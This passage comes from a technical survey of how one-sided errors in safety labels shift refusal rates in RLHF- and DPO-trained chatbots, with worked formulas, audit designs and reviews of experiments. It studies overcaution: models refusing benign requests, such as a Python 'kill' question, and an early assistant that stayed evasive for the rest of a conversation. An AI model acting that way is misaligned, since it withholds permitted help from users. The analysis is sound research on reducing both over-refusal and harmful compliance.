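The loss depends only on the label multiplied by the difference in reward. Swapping the responses changes the sign of both, so the loss stays the same, and we can swap each pair with probability one half without affecting training. Afterwards, a share π_p of the pairs whose first response is truly better are in their original order and have error rate ε_p. The rest have been swapped and have error rate ε_n. The average error rate across both groups is the rate in the lemma, and by symmetry it is the same for pairs whose second response is better. In Nishimori and colleagues' illustration, π_p is 0.8, ε_p is 0 and ε_n is 0.5, which gives a symmetric rate of 0.1.

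Position bias is one error the lemma can handle. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that most language models it tested as judges favour the response shown first. Suppose a judge wrongly chooses the first response 20% of the time and the second 5% of the time. If the refusal is equally likely to appear in either position, the judge wrongly chooses refusal and compliance at the same rate, 12.5% each.

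Even so, the proof depends on a condition that the paper does not state. It shows that swapping makes the average error rates equal, but equal averages don't guarantee equal losses. Suppose an annotation tool always shows the refusal first, and half the prompts in the dataset are harmful. The same judge makes errors on 20% of the benign prompts and 5% of the harmful ones. Swapping pairs after the judge has labelled them makes the average 12.5% in both directions, but every benign prompt still has an error rate of 20%. The trained chatbot refuses 3.0% of benign requests and 62% of harmful ones, instead of the 1.8% and 41% that symmetric noise would produce. The lemma's result holds only if the developer randomises the order of the responses before the judge sees them.

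Symmetric noise also lowers the refusal rate on the harmful prompt, from 84% to 41%. Noise that leans towards refusal causes a smaller drop.

### Errors that follow the refusal

Randomising the order does not help if annotators favour the refusal itself. They favour it when it comes first, and after a swap they favour it when it comes second. In the lemma's notation, the two error rates trade places:

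| Position of the refusal | Wrongly choosing the second response (ε_p) | Wrongly choosing the first response (ε_n) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 20% |
| Second | 20% | 5% |

No single pair of values for ε_p and ε_n describes these annotators, because their error rate depends on which response is the refusal. The noise is therefore content-dependent, and the lemma doesn't cover it. An audit could easily miss this. If there were equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts and the responses were in random order, a table of errors by position would show 12.5% in both directions, and the developer would conclude that the noise was symmetric. Grouping the errors by whether they favour the refusal would reveal the 20% and 5% rates.

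Nishimori and colleagues introduce asymmetric noise with the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's responses to those of an older model, whatever their quality. That preference depends on which model wrote the response, not on its position, so their example has the same problem. They acknowledge that their analysis assumes noise that does not depend on content, and that real preference data often violate this assumption, for example because annotators make more mistakes when two responses are similar.

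One useful guarantee in their theory can hold despite the noise. If the learned rewards rank all responses in the right order, the trained chatbot will earn a higher average true reward than the reference model. Symmetric noise below one half never reverses a ranking. Errors that favour refusal do reverse it for borderline prompts, since p̃ is above one half whenever p is above 0.40. For clear-cut prompts the order stays correct, but an improvement over the reference model is a weak guarantee. A chatbot that refuses 62% of harmful requests is better than one that refuses 10%, but it still falls well short of the 84% refusal rate that correct labels would have given.

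Letting the error rate vary between pairs is not enough to represent a bias towards refusal. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate probability of error for each pair from features such as the length of the responses and the model's reward margin. These features are designed to stay the same when the two responses are swapped, so the estimated probability of error is the same in both directions. An annotator who favours refusals, however, wrongly prefers a refusal more often than they wrongly prefer a compliant response.

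*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates a case closer to this problem by concentrating the wrong labels on pairs that differ in a feature unrelated to the true preference. Similar errors might occur if annotators reacted to how apologetic a response sounds. When the features had a skewed distribution, these errors shifted the direction that DPO learned away from the true one. None of the methods compared recovered the true direction when 40% of the labels were reversed.

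Experiments that reverse labels at random cannot detect this effect. *PLC-DPO* (2026) tests its training method by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in each pair with the same probability, up to 30%. Nishimori and colleagues also reverse labels at random in their language model experiments. Good results in such tests show that a method tolerates symmetric noise, but not how it would handle annotators who favour refusals.

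### Which way labellers lean

Whether labellers favour refusals varies with who they are and what they are judging. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) extracted recurring differences between paired responses and measured how each was associated with the chance of being chosen, controlling for length. In data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous responses, refusing the request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. Movva and colleagues warn that mixing such datasets may give a model contradictory signals.

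*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that refusal is not a strong predictor of which response annotators chose in HH-RLHF. This finding and the HH-RLHF result can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Movva and colleagues also found that deflecting or expressing uncertainty lowered the win rate in HH-RLHF by 14 points. If annotators reward refusals of dangerous requests and penalise evasive replies to ordinary ones, the effects could largely cancel when an analysis pools all prompts. Accurate labels would produce roughly the same pattern, so a weak overall preference does not show that the labels are biased towards or against refusal.

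Replacing human votes with a model's judgements can change the bias in the labels. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared the two on 49,938 single-turn exchanges from Chatbot Arena. The table covers "ethical refusals", which cite harm, law or morality as the reason for declining.

| Who judged | Refusal won | Refusal lost | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8% | 51% | 41% |
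| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% |

After controls for length and other factors, refusing on ethical grounds reduced a response's win rate by 32 points when users judged it and by 12 when GPT-4o did. For technical refusals, such as a model explaining that it has no access to live data, the reduction was about 20 points with both. GPT-4o was therefore more lenient than users specifically towards ethical refusals.

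*Diverging Preferences* (2024) looked at pairs of one refusal and one compliant response on which human annotators disagreed, and found that model judges tended to favour compliance. The judges in Pasch's data also voted against ethical refusals more often than for them, though they leaned towards compliance less strongly than users did. The two findings may therefore be less opposed than they seem.

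If we ignore ties, the odds that an ethical refusal wins are about four times as high when GPT-4o judges as when users do. Switching from users' votes to GPT-4o's would multiply the chatbot's odds of refusing by about four at β = 1 and by about 16 at β = 0.5. These estimates are rough because Pasch's figures combine many prompts and some of the competing responses were also refusals.

None of these figures is an error rate. Pasch explicitly takes no position on whether the users or the models are right, and Arena users voted for the response they preferred, without a safety policy to apply. Their votes become safety errors only if a developer trains on them as labels for which response the policy requires. To calculate ρ_b and ρ_h, someone would have to judge the pairs under that policy, separately for benign and harmful prompts.

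### Labels on single responses

One way to reduce the confusion is to ask about helpfulness and safety in two questions. In Dai and colleagues' study, crowdworkers' agreement was 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. Annotators also labelled each response harmful or harmless on its own, and errors in these labels affect refusals differently from errors in comparisons.

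In Safe RLHF, the cost model's loss for each pair contains a Bradley–Terry ranking term, plus a term for each response y:

−ln σ(s · c(y)),

where c(y) is the cost, and s is +1 if annotators labelled the response harmful and −1 if they labelled it harmless. If the model learned from this second kind of term alone, the best cost would be

c(y) = ln[η̃/(1 − η̃)].

The cost is positive exactly when η̃ exceeds one half, so the analysis of guard classifiers applies directly. Unequal error rates shift the boundary between safe and unsafe in the same way.

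Dai and colleagues describe the boundary as an imaginary response with a cost of zero, so labelling a response harmful amounts to ranking it as more harmful than the imaginary one. The lemma still doesn't apply, because the imaginary response is the same in every comparison and a false alarm always ranks the real response as more harmful, whichever order we write them in.

The costs influence refusals through the training objective. Reinforcement learning maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, and λ rises while the average cost is above its limit. In the Python question, the useful command has a reward 2 points higher than the apology. If the word "kill" leads annotators to label the command harmful 60% of the time, while they label the apology harmful 1% of the time, the costs are 0.4 and −4.6, a difference of 5 points. Once λ exceeds 0.4, the apology has the higher combined score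 and the chatbot learns to refuse. If annotators labelled both responses harmful 1% of the time, the costs would be equal and the command would score higher at any λ.

Noise can also make the cost limit impossible to meet. With ρ_b = 0.20, even a perfectly harmless response has a cost of −1.4, because annotators label a fifth of such responses harmful. Suppose the developer requires an average cost of −2 or lower. This limit could be met with correct labels, since a response with an η of 0.02 would have a cost of −3.9. With the noisy labels, no response has a low enough cost, so λ keeps rising and helpfulness matters less and less. The ranking term can stretch the scale of the costs, so the limit is less rigid in the full model than in this calculation.

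*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes successors that replace the limit on average cost. One of them, HC-RLHF, requires the chatbot to meet the limit with high probability. This stricter guarantee does not make the cost model's scores more accurate if that model learned from biased labels.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the ranking term itself causes false alarms. Even when both responses are safe, the term raises the cost of the less safe one, possibly above zero. A prompt with k responses has k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so they expect the comparisons to outweigh the labels as k grows.

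That count doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes the safety labels of both responses in every pair. If five safe responses all start with a cost of zero, the least safe one appears in four comparisons, each of which pushes its cost up by half a unit. If its safety label counted only once, it would push the cost down by half a unit, and the cost would rise overall. In the published loss the label counts four times, so it cancels the upward push, and the costs of the other four responses fall. The number of comparisons alone therefore doesn't produce the error, though limited training or a model that can't fit every response might.

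Pandit and colleagues also give examples in which the cost model seems to react to individual words. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, it scored the advice to "call a locksmith or wait" as unsafe. It also scored as unsafe a reply that refused to help with obtaining government data and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". False alarms on compliant answers make the chatbot more likely to refuse after training, while false alarms on refusals make it less likely to. To predict over-refusal, a developer therefore needs ρ_b separately for compliant answers and for refusals, not only for all responses together.

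Their own cost model uses only single-response labels, which avoids any conflict with the rankings but may lose useful information. When Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's scores as the cost, training improved harmlessness much less than it did with their combined model.

Errors in single-response labels can also cause errors in preference pairs, because SafeDPO uses these labels to decide which pairs to swap. Suppose annotators always label refusals safe and always find the compliant answer more helpful. The false-alarm rate for compliant answers then becomes the pairs' ρ_b, and the miss rate becomes their ρ_h. Shuffling the order of the responses changes neither rate.

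## Whether label errors change refusal rates in trained models

In theory, one-sided label errors change how often a trained model refuses. Blaming them for the refusals of real models requires evidence for three claims:

1. Safety labels contain one-sided errors.
2. Changing the labels changes how often the trained model refuses.
3. The effect is large enough to explain a material share of the over-refusal or under-refusal that we observe.

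The audits of BeaverTails and Civil Comments give only tentative support for the first claim, because the direction of the errors depends on who rechecks the labels. HH-RLHF provides more evidence, since researchers have examined both its labels and the models trained on it.

### What annotators rewarded in HH-RLHF

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) reread about 4,200 conversations that annotators had chosen as the less harmful of two, and sorted them into three groups.

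| Group | What the model does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Misunderstands, repeats the question or produces nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request or expresses harmful views about a minority | 43.7% |

The 43.7% is not a miss rate, because annotators judged only which of two responses was more harmful. When both were harmful, choosing the milder one as the better response was correct.

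The hand audit's 43.7% is also much higher than the 6.6% of chosen responses in HH-RLHF that Kumar and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini judge classified as unsafe. Part of the gap may come from the sample, since about 73% of HH-RLHF concerns helpfulness and the hand audit covered only the rest. If Kumar and colleagues' sample had the same mix and every chosen response in the helpfulness part was safe, a rate of 43.7% in the harmlessness part would be about 12% overall. The judge's tendency to miss harm may explain some of the remaining difference.

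The 44.5% figure matters more for over-refusal. Preferring a confused reply to a harmful one is reasonable, but training on that preference teaches a chatbot that failing to answer is a good way to be harmless.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant on crowdworkers' comparisons of model replies, and it often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's researchers later attributed this behaviour to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests.

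Anthropic responded later the same year with Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own responses according to a written list of principles. A model then compares pairs of responses using such principles, and its choices replace the human labels for harmlessness. Anthropic wanted an assistant that explains its objections to a harmful request instead of evading it. It told the crowdworkers who evaluated the new models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses.

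The episode is good evidence that preference labels can make a model evasive. But the original crowdworkers had followed Anthropic's instructions, so a noise correction would not have changed their labels. Constitutional AI also changed the labeller, the criterion and the training procedure together, so we can't credit the result to any one of them.

Chehbouni and colleagues also used DPO to train three older models, chosen because they had not had extensive safety training. They compared training on the helpfulness data alone, the full dataset, and the full dataset minus conversations whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The table gives refusal rates on XSTest.

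| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| | Without identity terms | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| | Without identity terms | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
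| | Without identity terms | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Some of these apparent refusals express confusion instead. The team detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear in replies like "I'm so sorry I don't understand". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full dataset and in 0.1% after training on helpfulness data alone.

Refusals also varied greatly between demographic groups. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% that contained "young" and 20% that contained "older". Chehbouni and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate some groups with harm, since "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness data and "young" and "old" in the helpfulness data. Removing the identity terms lowered refusals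 for nearly all groups, but it also lowered GPT-2's refusals of unsafe prompts, so part of the improvement may reflect less safety training.

All these comparisons change which conversations the model sees but keep the label on each conversation the same. They show that HH-RLHF causes over-refusal, but correct labels could also cause it if certain groups appear mostly in hostile prompts.

### The same pairs with different labels

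Lyu and Rahmani (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, where they kept the preference pairs fixed and changed only the labels.

Symbolic Preference Labeling has a language model answer fixed questions about each prompt and response, such as what the topic is, whether the prompt asks for a specific method, and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn the answers into one of five verdicts. From best to worst, these are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the better verdict becomes the preferred one.

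In an earlier version, the language model described the prompt separately with each response, and its two descriptions differed in 291 of 481 pairs. In the new version, it describes the prompt once, without seeing a response, and the rules use that description for both responses. The new version gave a preference for 465 of the pairs, and 65 of those preferences (14%) were the opposite of the original ones.

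Lyu and Rahmani used DPO to train Google's Gemma-4-12B on the 465 pairs, five times with each set of labels. They matched the runs by random seed and kept all other settings the same. They then measured refusals on 1,319 benign prompts that resemble harmful ones and 655 toxic prompts, all from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal.

Changing the labels reduced over-refusal. The model refused 43.81% of the 1,319 benign prompts after training on the original labels and 40.82% after training on the new ones. The difference is −2.99 percentage points (95% interval −4.15 to −1.82), or about 39 prompts. Refusals of toxic prompts differed by +0.24 points (interval −0.04 to 0.53), which is too small to distinguish from no change.

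Unexpectedly, the model refused fewer benign prompts even though the number of pairs whose labels favoured refusing rose from about 30 to 90. Each of the 465 pairs contains one refusal and one compliant response, and the published counts imply that between 62 and 64 of the 65 reversed labels switched from preferring the compliant response to preferring the refusal.

A second comparison shows the same pattern. Lyu and Rahmani also had the language model judge each response directly from a one-sentence description of each rule, without first answering the set questions. They then retrained Gemma on the 443 pairs for which this judge also had a preference.

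| Labels on the 443 pairs | Pairs that favour refusing | Benign prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 11, by its own verdicts | 45.6% | 84.8% |
| Original | At most 31 | 44.6% | 85.1% |
| New | 84 | 40.5% | 85.0% |

Before training, Gemma refused 45.2% of the benign prompts and 86.1% of the toxic ones. The more often the labels favoured refusing, the less often the trained model refused benign prompts.

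This doesn't refute the formula for preference pairs, which concerns prompts the model trains on, not how it generalises to new ones. The new labels favour refusals only when a prompt asks for a method or step-by-step instructions on a sensitive topic, so they may have helped the model tell such requests from harmless ones. But that should also have increased refusals of toxic prompts, and there was no detectable increase. The experiment therefore supports the claim that labels affect refusals, but not the more specific claim that errors favouring refusal cause over-refusal.

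The comparison also can't show which labels were errors, because neither set is known to be correct. Replacing the original language model's descriptions of the prompts with those of two other models reversed 46 of the 465 labels in one case and 40 in the other. Of 182 prompts that human raters had also described, the original model marked 43 as asking for step-by-step instructions when the raters' most common answer was that they did not. The opposite disagreement never occurred.

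Lyu and Rahmani call both comparisons exploratory, and planned the second after seeing the results of the first. They tested only one trained model, on selected pairs, and counted refusals by searching the first 400 characters of each response for stock phrases.

The drop of 2.99 points was small, about a fifteenth of the 43.81% over-refusal rate. But the training was brief, with 177 update steps at a low learning rate, and Gemma already refused 45% of the benign prompts when it started. Longer training on the same labels might have had a larger effect.

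### Reversing labels on purpose

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed a known share of the labels in a collection of about 102,000 safety pairs, then trained reward models on the collection. They picked the pairs at random in some runs, and in others picked those that most strongly reinforced safety, which they identified from features inside a reward model that separated preferred from rejected responses. The table gives the reward models' scores on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test.

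| Labels reversed | 1-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| 5%, at random | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| 0.5%, most safety-relevant | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| 5%, most safety-relevant | 71.8 | 75.1 |

Reversing about 500 well-chosen labels did far more damage than reversing about 5,000 random ones. This fits the theory that random errors at a low rate don't change the ranking of responses, while errors concentrated on one kind of content can reverse it. The overall error rate may therefore be a poor measure of the harm the errors do.

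Real annotators probably don't make the same errors as this attack, since they are less likely to mislabel pairs where the difference between safe and unsafe is clearest. Shi and colleagues also tested errors in only one direction, against safety, and scored the reward models without training a chatbot on them. Their results don't show how many more harmful requests a chatbot would answer, or whether it would refuse fewer harmless ones.

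### Refusal wording

Models can over-refuse heavily even when every label is correct. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary instructions. They varied only how the training responses refused the harmful requests. A typical refusal opens with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gives reasons.

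The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied after training. Higher compliance is better on XSTest and OKTest, which contain harmless prompts that look harmful, and lower compliance is better on AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, which contain harmful requests.

| Training responses to harmful requests | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
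| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then reasons | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Reasons, with the refusal sentence last | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Dropping the refusal sentence raised compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts by 32 points. Safety fell slightly, with compliance on MaliciousInstruct rising from 2% to 6%. Opening with "Thank you for asking!", which has nothing to do with refusing, reduced compliance with harmless prompts almost as much as the refusal sentence did. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from using a fixed opening, whatever its wording.

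Training a model to open refusals with a stock sentence may make it rely on superficial cues. Kim and Kim examined which part of each of 79 XSTest prompts most affected the model's response. For the model trained with refusal sentences, the most influential part was a risky word in 61% of prompts and a meaningful part of the request in 9%. For the model trained on reasons alone, it was a meaningful part in 99%.

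They then added the refusal sentence only to training responses whose prompt contained a particular word. When that word was "shoot", compliance with harmless "shoot" prompts fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with harmless "kill" prompts hardly changed. The results for "money" are less clear. Compliance with harmless "money" prompts fell from 60% to 36% when the word was "money", but it also fell to 42% when the word was any of the other four. Only 6 percentage points of the 24-point drop therefore seem specific to "money".

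These results offer an explanation for refusals of the Python question that doesn't depend on mislabelled prompts. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports, for example, that Llama-2 answered the question by declining to help "harm or kill any living being, including a Python process".

### The mix of prompts

The choice of training prompts can have an even larger effect. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on adversarial harmful prompts, its refusal rate rose from 4.5% to 32–36% on ordinary benign prompts and from 20–22% to 74–84% on benign prompts written in the style of a jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safety training). A comparison run with the same amount of training had a much smaller effect, so fine-tuning in general does not explain the increases.

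The natural remedy is to add benign prompts that share features with the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the cues that set off refusals from harmful training prompts and writes benign prompts using them. This kept over-refusal much lower than adding general-purpose instructions did. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the developers built preference pairs for safe prompts in which the rejected response was an over-refusal, so that the reward model learned to penalise it.

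Safety training can make models less harmful with almost no over-refusal. Kumar and colleagues trained three models on preference pairs in which their judge had confirmed that the preferred response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. With ordinary DPO, harmful responses fell from at least 73% on each of three test sets to an average of 23.5%, while over-refusal on XSTest stayed near zero. They did not train on the unfiltered pairs for comparison, so we can't tell whether the cleaner labels were responsible for these results.

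Label errors can also cause an unbalanced mix of prompts, so the two explanations partly overlap. In a pipeline like Nemotron's, the developers use a prompt's label to decide which kind of pair to build. If a classifier marks the Python question as harmful, the dataset loses an example that would have taught the model not to refuse it. Enough of these mistakes leave few benign "kill" prompts with good answers, and someone inspecting the finished dataset might notice the imbalance but not the label errors behind it.

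Refusal wording and adversarial prompts changed compliance or refusal rates by 30 to 60 percentage points in these experiments, while the label changes in Lyu and Rahmani's experiments changed them by 3 to 5 points. The models and the amount of training differed too much for a fair comparison, but the larger effects show that heavy over-refusal is weak evidence of bad labels.

### Can a shifted threshold explain both failures?

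Unequal label errors shift a guard's threshold, which makes one kind of mistake more common and the other less common. If models differed mainly in where that threshold lay, those that refused benign prompts more often would comply with harmful ones less often.

Al Hasan and Biswas looked for a trade-off between over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 openly available models. They found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) and concluded that the two are effectively independent.

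That conclusion depends heavily on one model. Airavata, developed for India, refused 40.7% of benign OR-Bench prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of toxic ones. Without it, the correlation in the published OR-Bench results is about −0.38. This is the direction expected from a shifted threshold, but with so few models it could still be chance. Measurement error probably weakens the correlation further, since two judge models agreed closely on which models over-refused (r = 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (r = 0.356).

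Signal detection theory helps explain the mixed results. If we treat over-refusals as false alarms and unsafe answers as misses, we can use each model's two error rates to calculate how well it distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones (its sensitivity, d′) and how far its criterion shifts from neutral. A negative shift means the model leans towards refusing.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Unsafe answers to toxic prompts | d′ | Shift |
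|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 | +1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 | −0.3 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 | −0.5 |

Llama and DeepSeek have fairly similar sensitivity but very different criteria, so a shifted threshold describes the contrast between them well. Qwen and Airavata have similar criteria, but Qwen is far better at telling harmful prompts from benign ones. No change of threshold would give Airavata Qwen's error rates. (Qwen's d′ is approximate, since its 0.16% amounts to about one response.)

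A single threshold also fails to describe some differences within one model. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful and harmless statements about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts about Jewish people, compared with 8.6% of benign prompts overall. It also gave slightly more unsafe answers to toxic prompts about this group (0.19%, against 0.11% overall), whereas a stricter threshold alone would have led to fewer. The unsafe-answer rates are tiny and depend on the judge, but the pattern looks more like a poorer ability to tell toxic prompts from benign ones than a stricter threshold.

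Unequal label errors could explain some of the difference between cautious and permissive models, as could a deliberate policy or a different mix of data. They are a poor explanation for models that often refuse benign prompts and also often answer harmful ones, unless the errors vary with content and so make the model worse at telling the two apart.

### A direct test

To settle whether label errors change refusal rates, researchers would need to add errors to safety labels at known, unequal rates and measure both over-refusal and under-refusal in the trained model. No published experiment seems to do this, although the literature is large and one may exist.

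An experiment could start with pairs of responses, one a refusal and one compliant, labelled by careful adjudicators. Researchers would flip a fixed share of the labels to favour refusal in one copy of the data, compliance in another, and each equally often in a third. In further copies, they would concentrate the same number of errors on prompts with words such as "kill". Keeping the prompts and response wording the same throughout would rule out the main alternative explanations.

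Such a test could distinguish between two predictions. If training passes the annotators' leaning towards refusal on to the model, error rates of 20% towards refusal and 5% towards compliance should raise refusals of both benign and harmful prompts. The formula for preference pairs predicts that the same error rates would raise refusals of benign prompts but lower refusals of clearly harmful ones.

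To measure how much real label errors contribute to over-refusal, researchers would also need to compare a model trained on a dataset's original labels with one trained on adjudicated labels for the same items. If the over-refusal rate were 40% with the original labels and 34% with the adjudicated ones, label errors would account for 15% of the first model's over-refusal.

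## Estimating the two error rates

Most corrections for label noise need values for ρ_b and ρ_h, but a dataset with one label per item doesn't determine them. A guard trained on it can learn η̃, the probability that annotators label an item harmful, but not how much of that probability comes from mistakes.

Suppose a well-trained guard's scores range from 0.18 for the mildest prompts to 0.93 for the worst. All three of these explanations fit the scores perfectly:

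| Explanation | ρ_b | ρ_h | Range of true harm probabilities (η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators make mistakes, and some prompts are clear-cut | 18% | 7% | 0 to 1 |
| Annotators make fewer mistakes, and no prompt is quite clear-cut | 10% | 2% | 0.09 to 0.94 |
| Annotators make no mistakes, and every prompt is uncertain | 0% | 0% | 0.18 to 0.93 |

Under class-conditional noise, η̃ can't fall below ρ_b or rise above 1 − ρ_h, so the scores cap ρ_b at 18% and ρ_h at 7%. More labels of the same kind would not narrow the range further. To choose among the explanations, a developer needs new information, such as expert judgements or extra annotators, or an assumption about the content.

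### Auditing a sample

In an expert audit, careful adjudicators recheck random samples of the "harmful" and "benign" labels. Let a be the share of "harmful" labels they overturn and b the share of "benign" labels they overturn. With q again the share of the dataset labelled harmful, Bayes' rule gives:

ρ_b = qa / [qa + (1 − q)(1 − b)]

ρ_h = (1 − q)b / [(1 − q)b + q(1 − a)]

For preference pairs, the two samples come from the pairs in which the refusal won and those in which the compliant answer won.

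The audit doesn't require class-conditional noise, because a random sample includes hard items in their true proportions. Its main drawback is that it is expensive when harm is rare. If 5% of 100,000 prompts are truly harmful, ρ_b is 5% and ρ_h is 20%, annotators will label 8,750 prompts harmful, of which 4,750 are actually benign, and 91,250 benign, of which 1,000 are actually harmful.

Suppose adjudicators check 500 labels of each kind. They overturn about 270 of the "harmful" labels, which gives a 95% interval for ρ_b of roughly 4.6% to 5.4%. They overturn only about five of the "benign" labels. If they overturn exactly five, the 95% interval for ρ_h is about 7% to 35%.

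The number of "benign" labels they need to check is approximately

n = ρ_h(1 − ρ_h)²(1 − q) / (p · SE²),

where p is the share of items that are truly harmful and SE is the standard error the developer will accept. A margin of 5 percentage points either way requires about 3,600 checks in this example. If only 1% of the prompts were harmful, it would require about 18,500. Both figures assume that the developer already knows a exactly.

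A guard's scores can reduce the number of labels the developer has to check. Suppose a tenth of the "benign" labels have suspicious scores, and that tenth contains 80% of the misses. Sampling it more heavily, and weighting the results to compensate, would roughly halve the number of checks. The developer still has to sample the remaining labels. In Zhu and colleagues' audit of Civil Comments, their algorithm had left about nine in ten of the disputed labels unflagged.

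The adjudicators' own mistakes also distort the estimate more when harmful prompts are rare. In the example, if they wrongly call 1% of benign prompts harmful, they will add about 900 spurious misses to the 1,000 real ones, raising the estimate of ρ_h from 20% to 32%.

Another approach is to have annotators label items whose true class is already known. With 250 truly harmful prompts, an estimated miss rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, however rare harm is in the full dataset. But the developer has to find those prompts without relying on the labels. If they all come from items labelled harmful, they include no misses, and the estimate of ρ_h is zero. If a red team writes them, the estimate applies to red-team prompts and may not hold for the rest of the dataset.

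Kye, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation*, train a model to predict the noisy labels, then average its predictions over each class in a small clean set with equal numbers from each class. Because the method uses predictions instead of counting annotators' labels, it works even if annotators never labelled the clean items, but it overestimates the error rates when some items are borderline. Suppose ρ_b is 20%, ρ_h is 5% and the truly harmful prompts have an average η of 0.9. The average prediction for them is 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.875, so the estimated miss rate is 12.5% instead of 5%. Kye and colleagues tested the method on images, where the class is usually clear from the content.

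### Several annotators per item

Extra annotators can replace the expert if their mistakes are independent. The Dawid–Skene model (1979) gives each annotator their own ρ_b and ρ_h. The usual procedure starts by treating the majority vote as correct and calculating each annotator's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is harmful, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

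Two annotators are not enough. The agreement rate in BeaverTails left two equations for three unknowns, and a third annotator supplies the missing one. If all annotators have the same error rates, the probability that k of them all label an item harmful is

m_k = p(1 − ρ_h)^k + (1 − p)ρ_b^k.

We can use m₁, m₂ and m₃ to calculate s = (m₃ − m₁m₂)/(m₂ − m₁²) and t = s·m₁ − m₂. The solutions of z² − sz + t = 0 are 1 − ρ_h and ρ_b. The larger one is 1 − ρ_h if ρ_b + ρ_h < 1.

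In every row of the next table, each annotator labels 32.5% of items harmful and any two annotators both label 22.4% harmful, so only the last column distinguishes the rows.

| ρ_b | ρ_h | Truly harmful (p) | All three annotators say "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.0% | 0% | 20.6% | 20.9% |
| 10.0% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 18.5% |
| 0% | 31.2% | 47.2% | 15.4% |

Three annotators also suffice when their error rates differ. There are then seven unknowns (p and two rates for each annotator) and seven independent equations, because the probabilities of the eight possible label patterns sum to one. Having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) establishes uniqueness using Kruskal's theorem, which gives conditions under which a three-way table of probabilities can be broken down in only one way.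 With two classes, the theorem requires each annotator's labels to carry some information about the true class. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that two independent labels are too few. *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) applies the same theorem to more than three labellers by dividing them into three groups.

The independence assumption is the weak point for safety labels. If we change the middle row of the table so that 5% of all items are benign prompts containing "kill" that every annotator labels harmful, the true ρ_b becomes 16.4% and the true ρ_h stays at 15%. The equations give 10.2% and 12.1%, because under the independence assumption unanimous harmful labels are evidence of real harm. Both estimates are too low, and they wrongly make ρ_h the larger rate.

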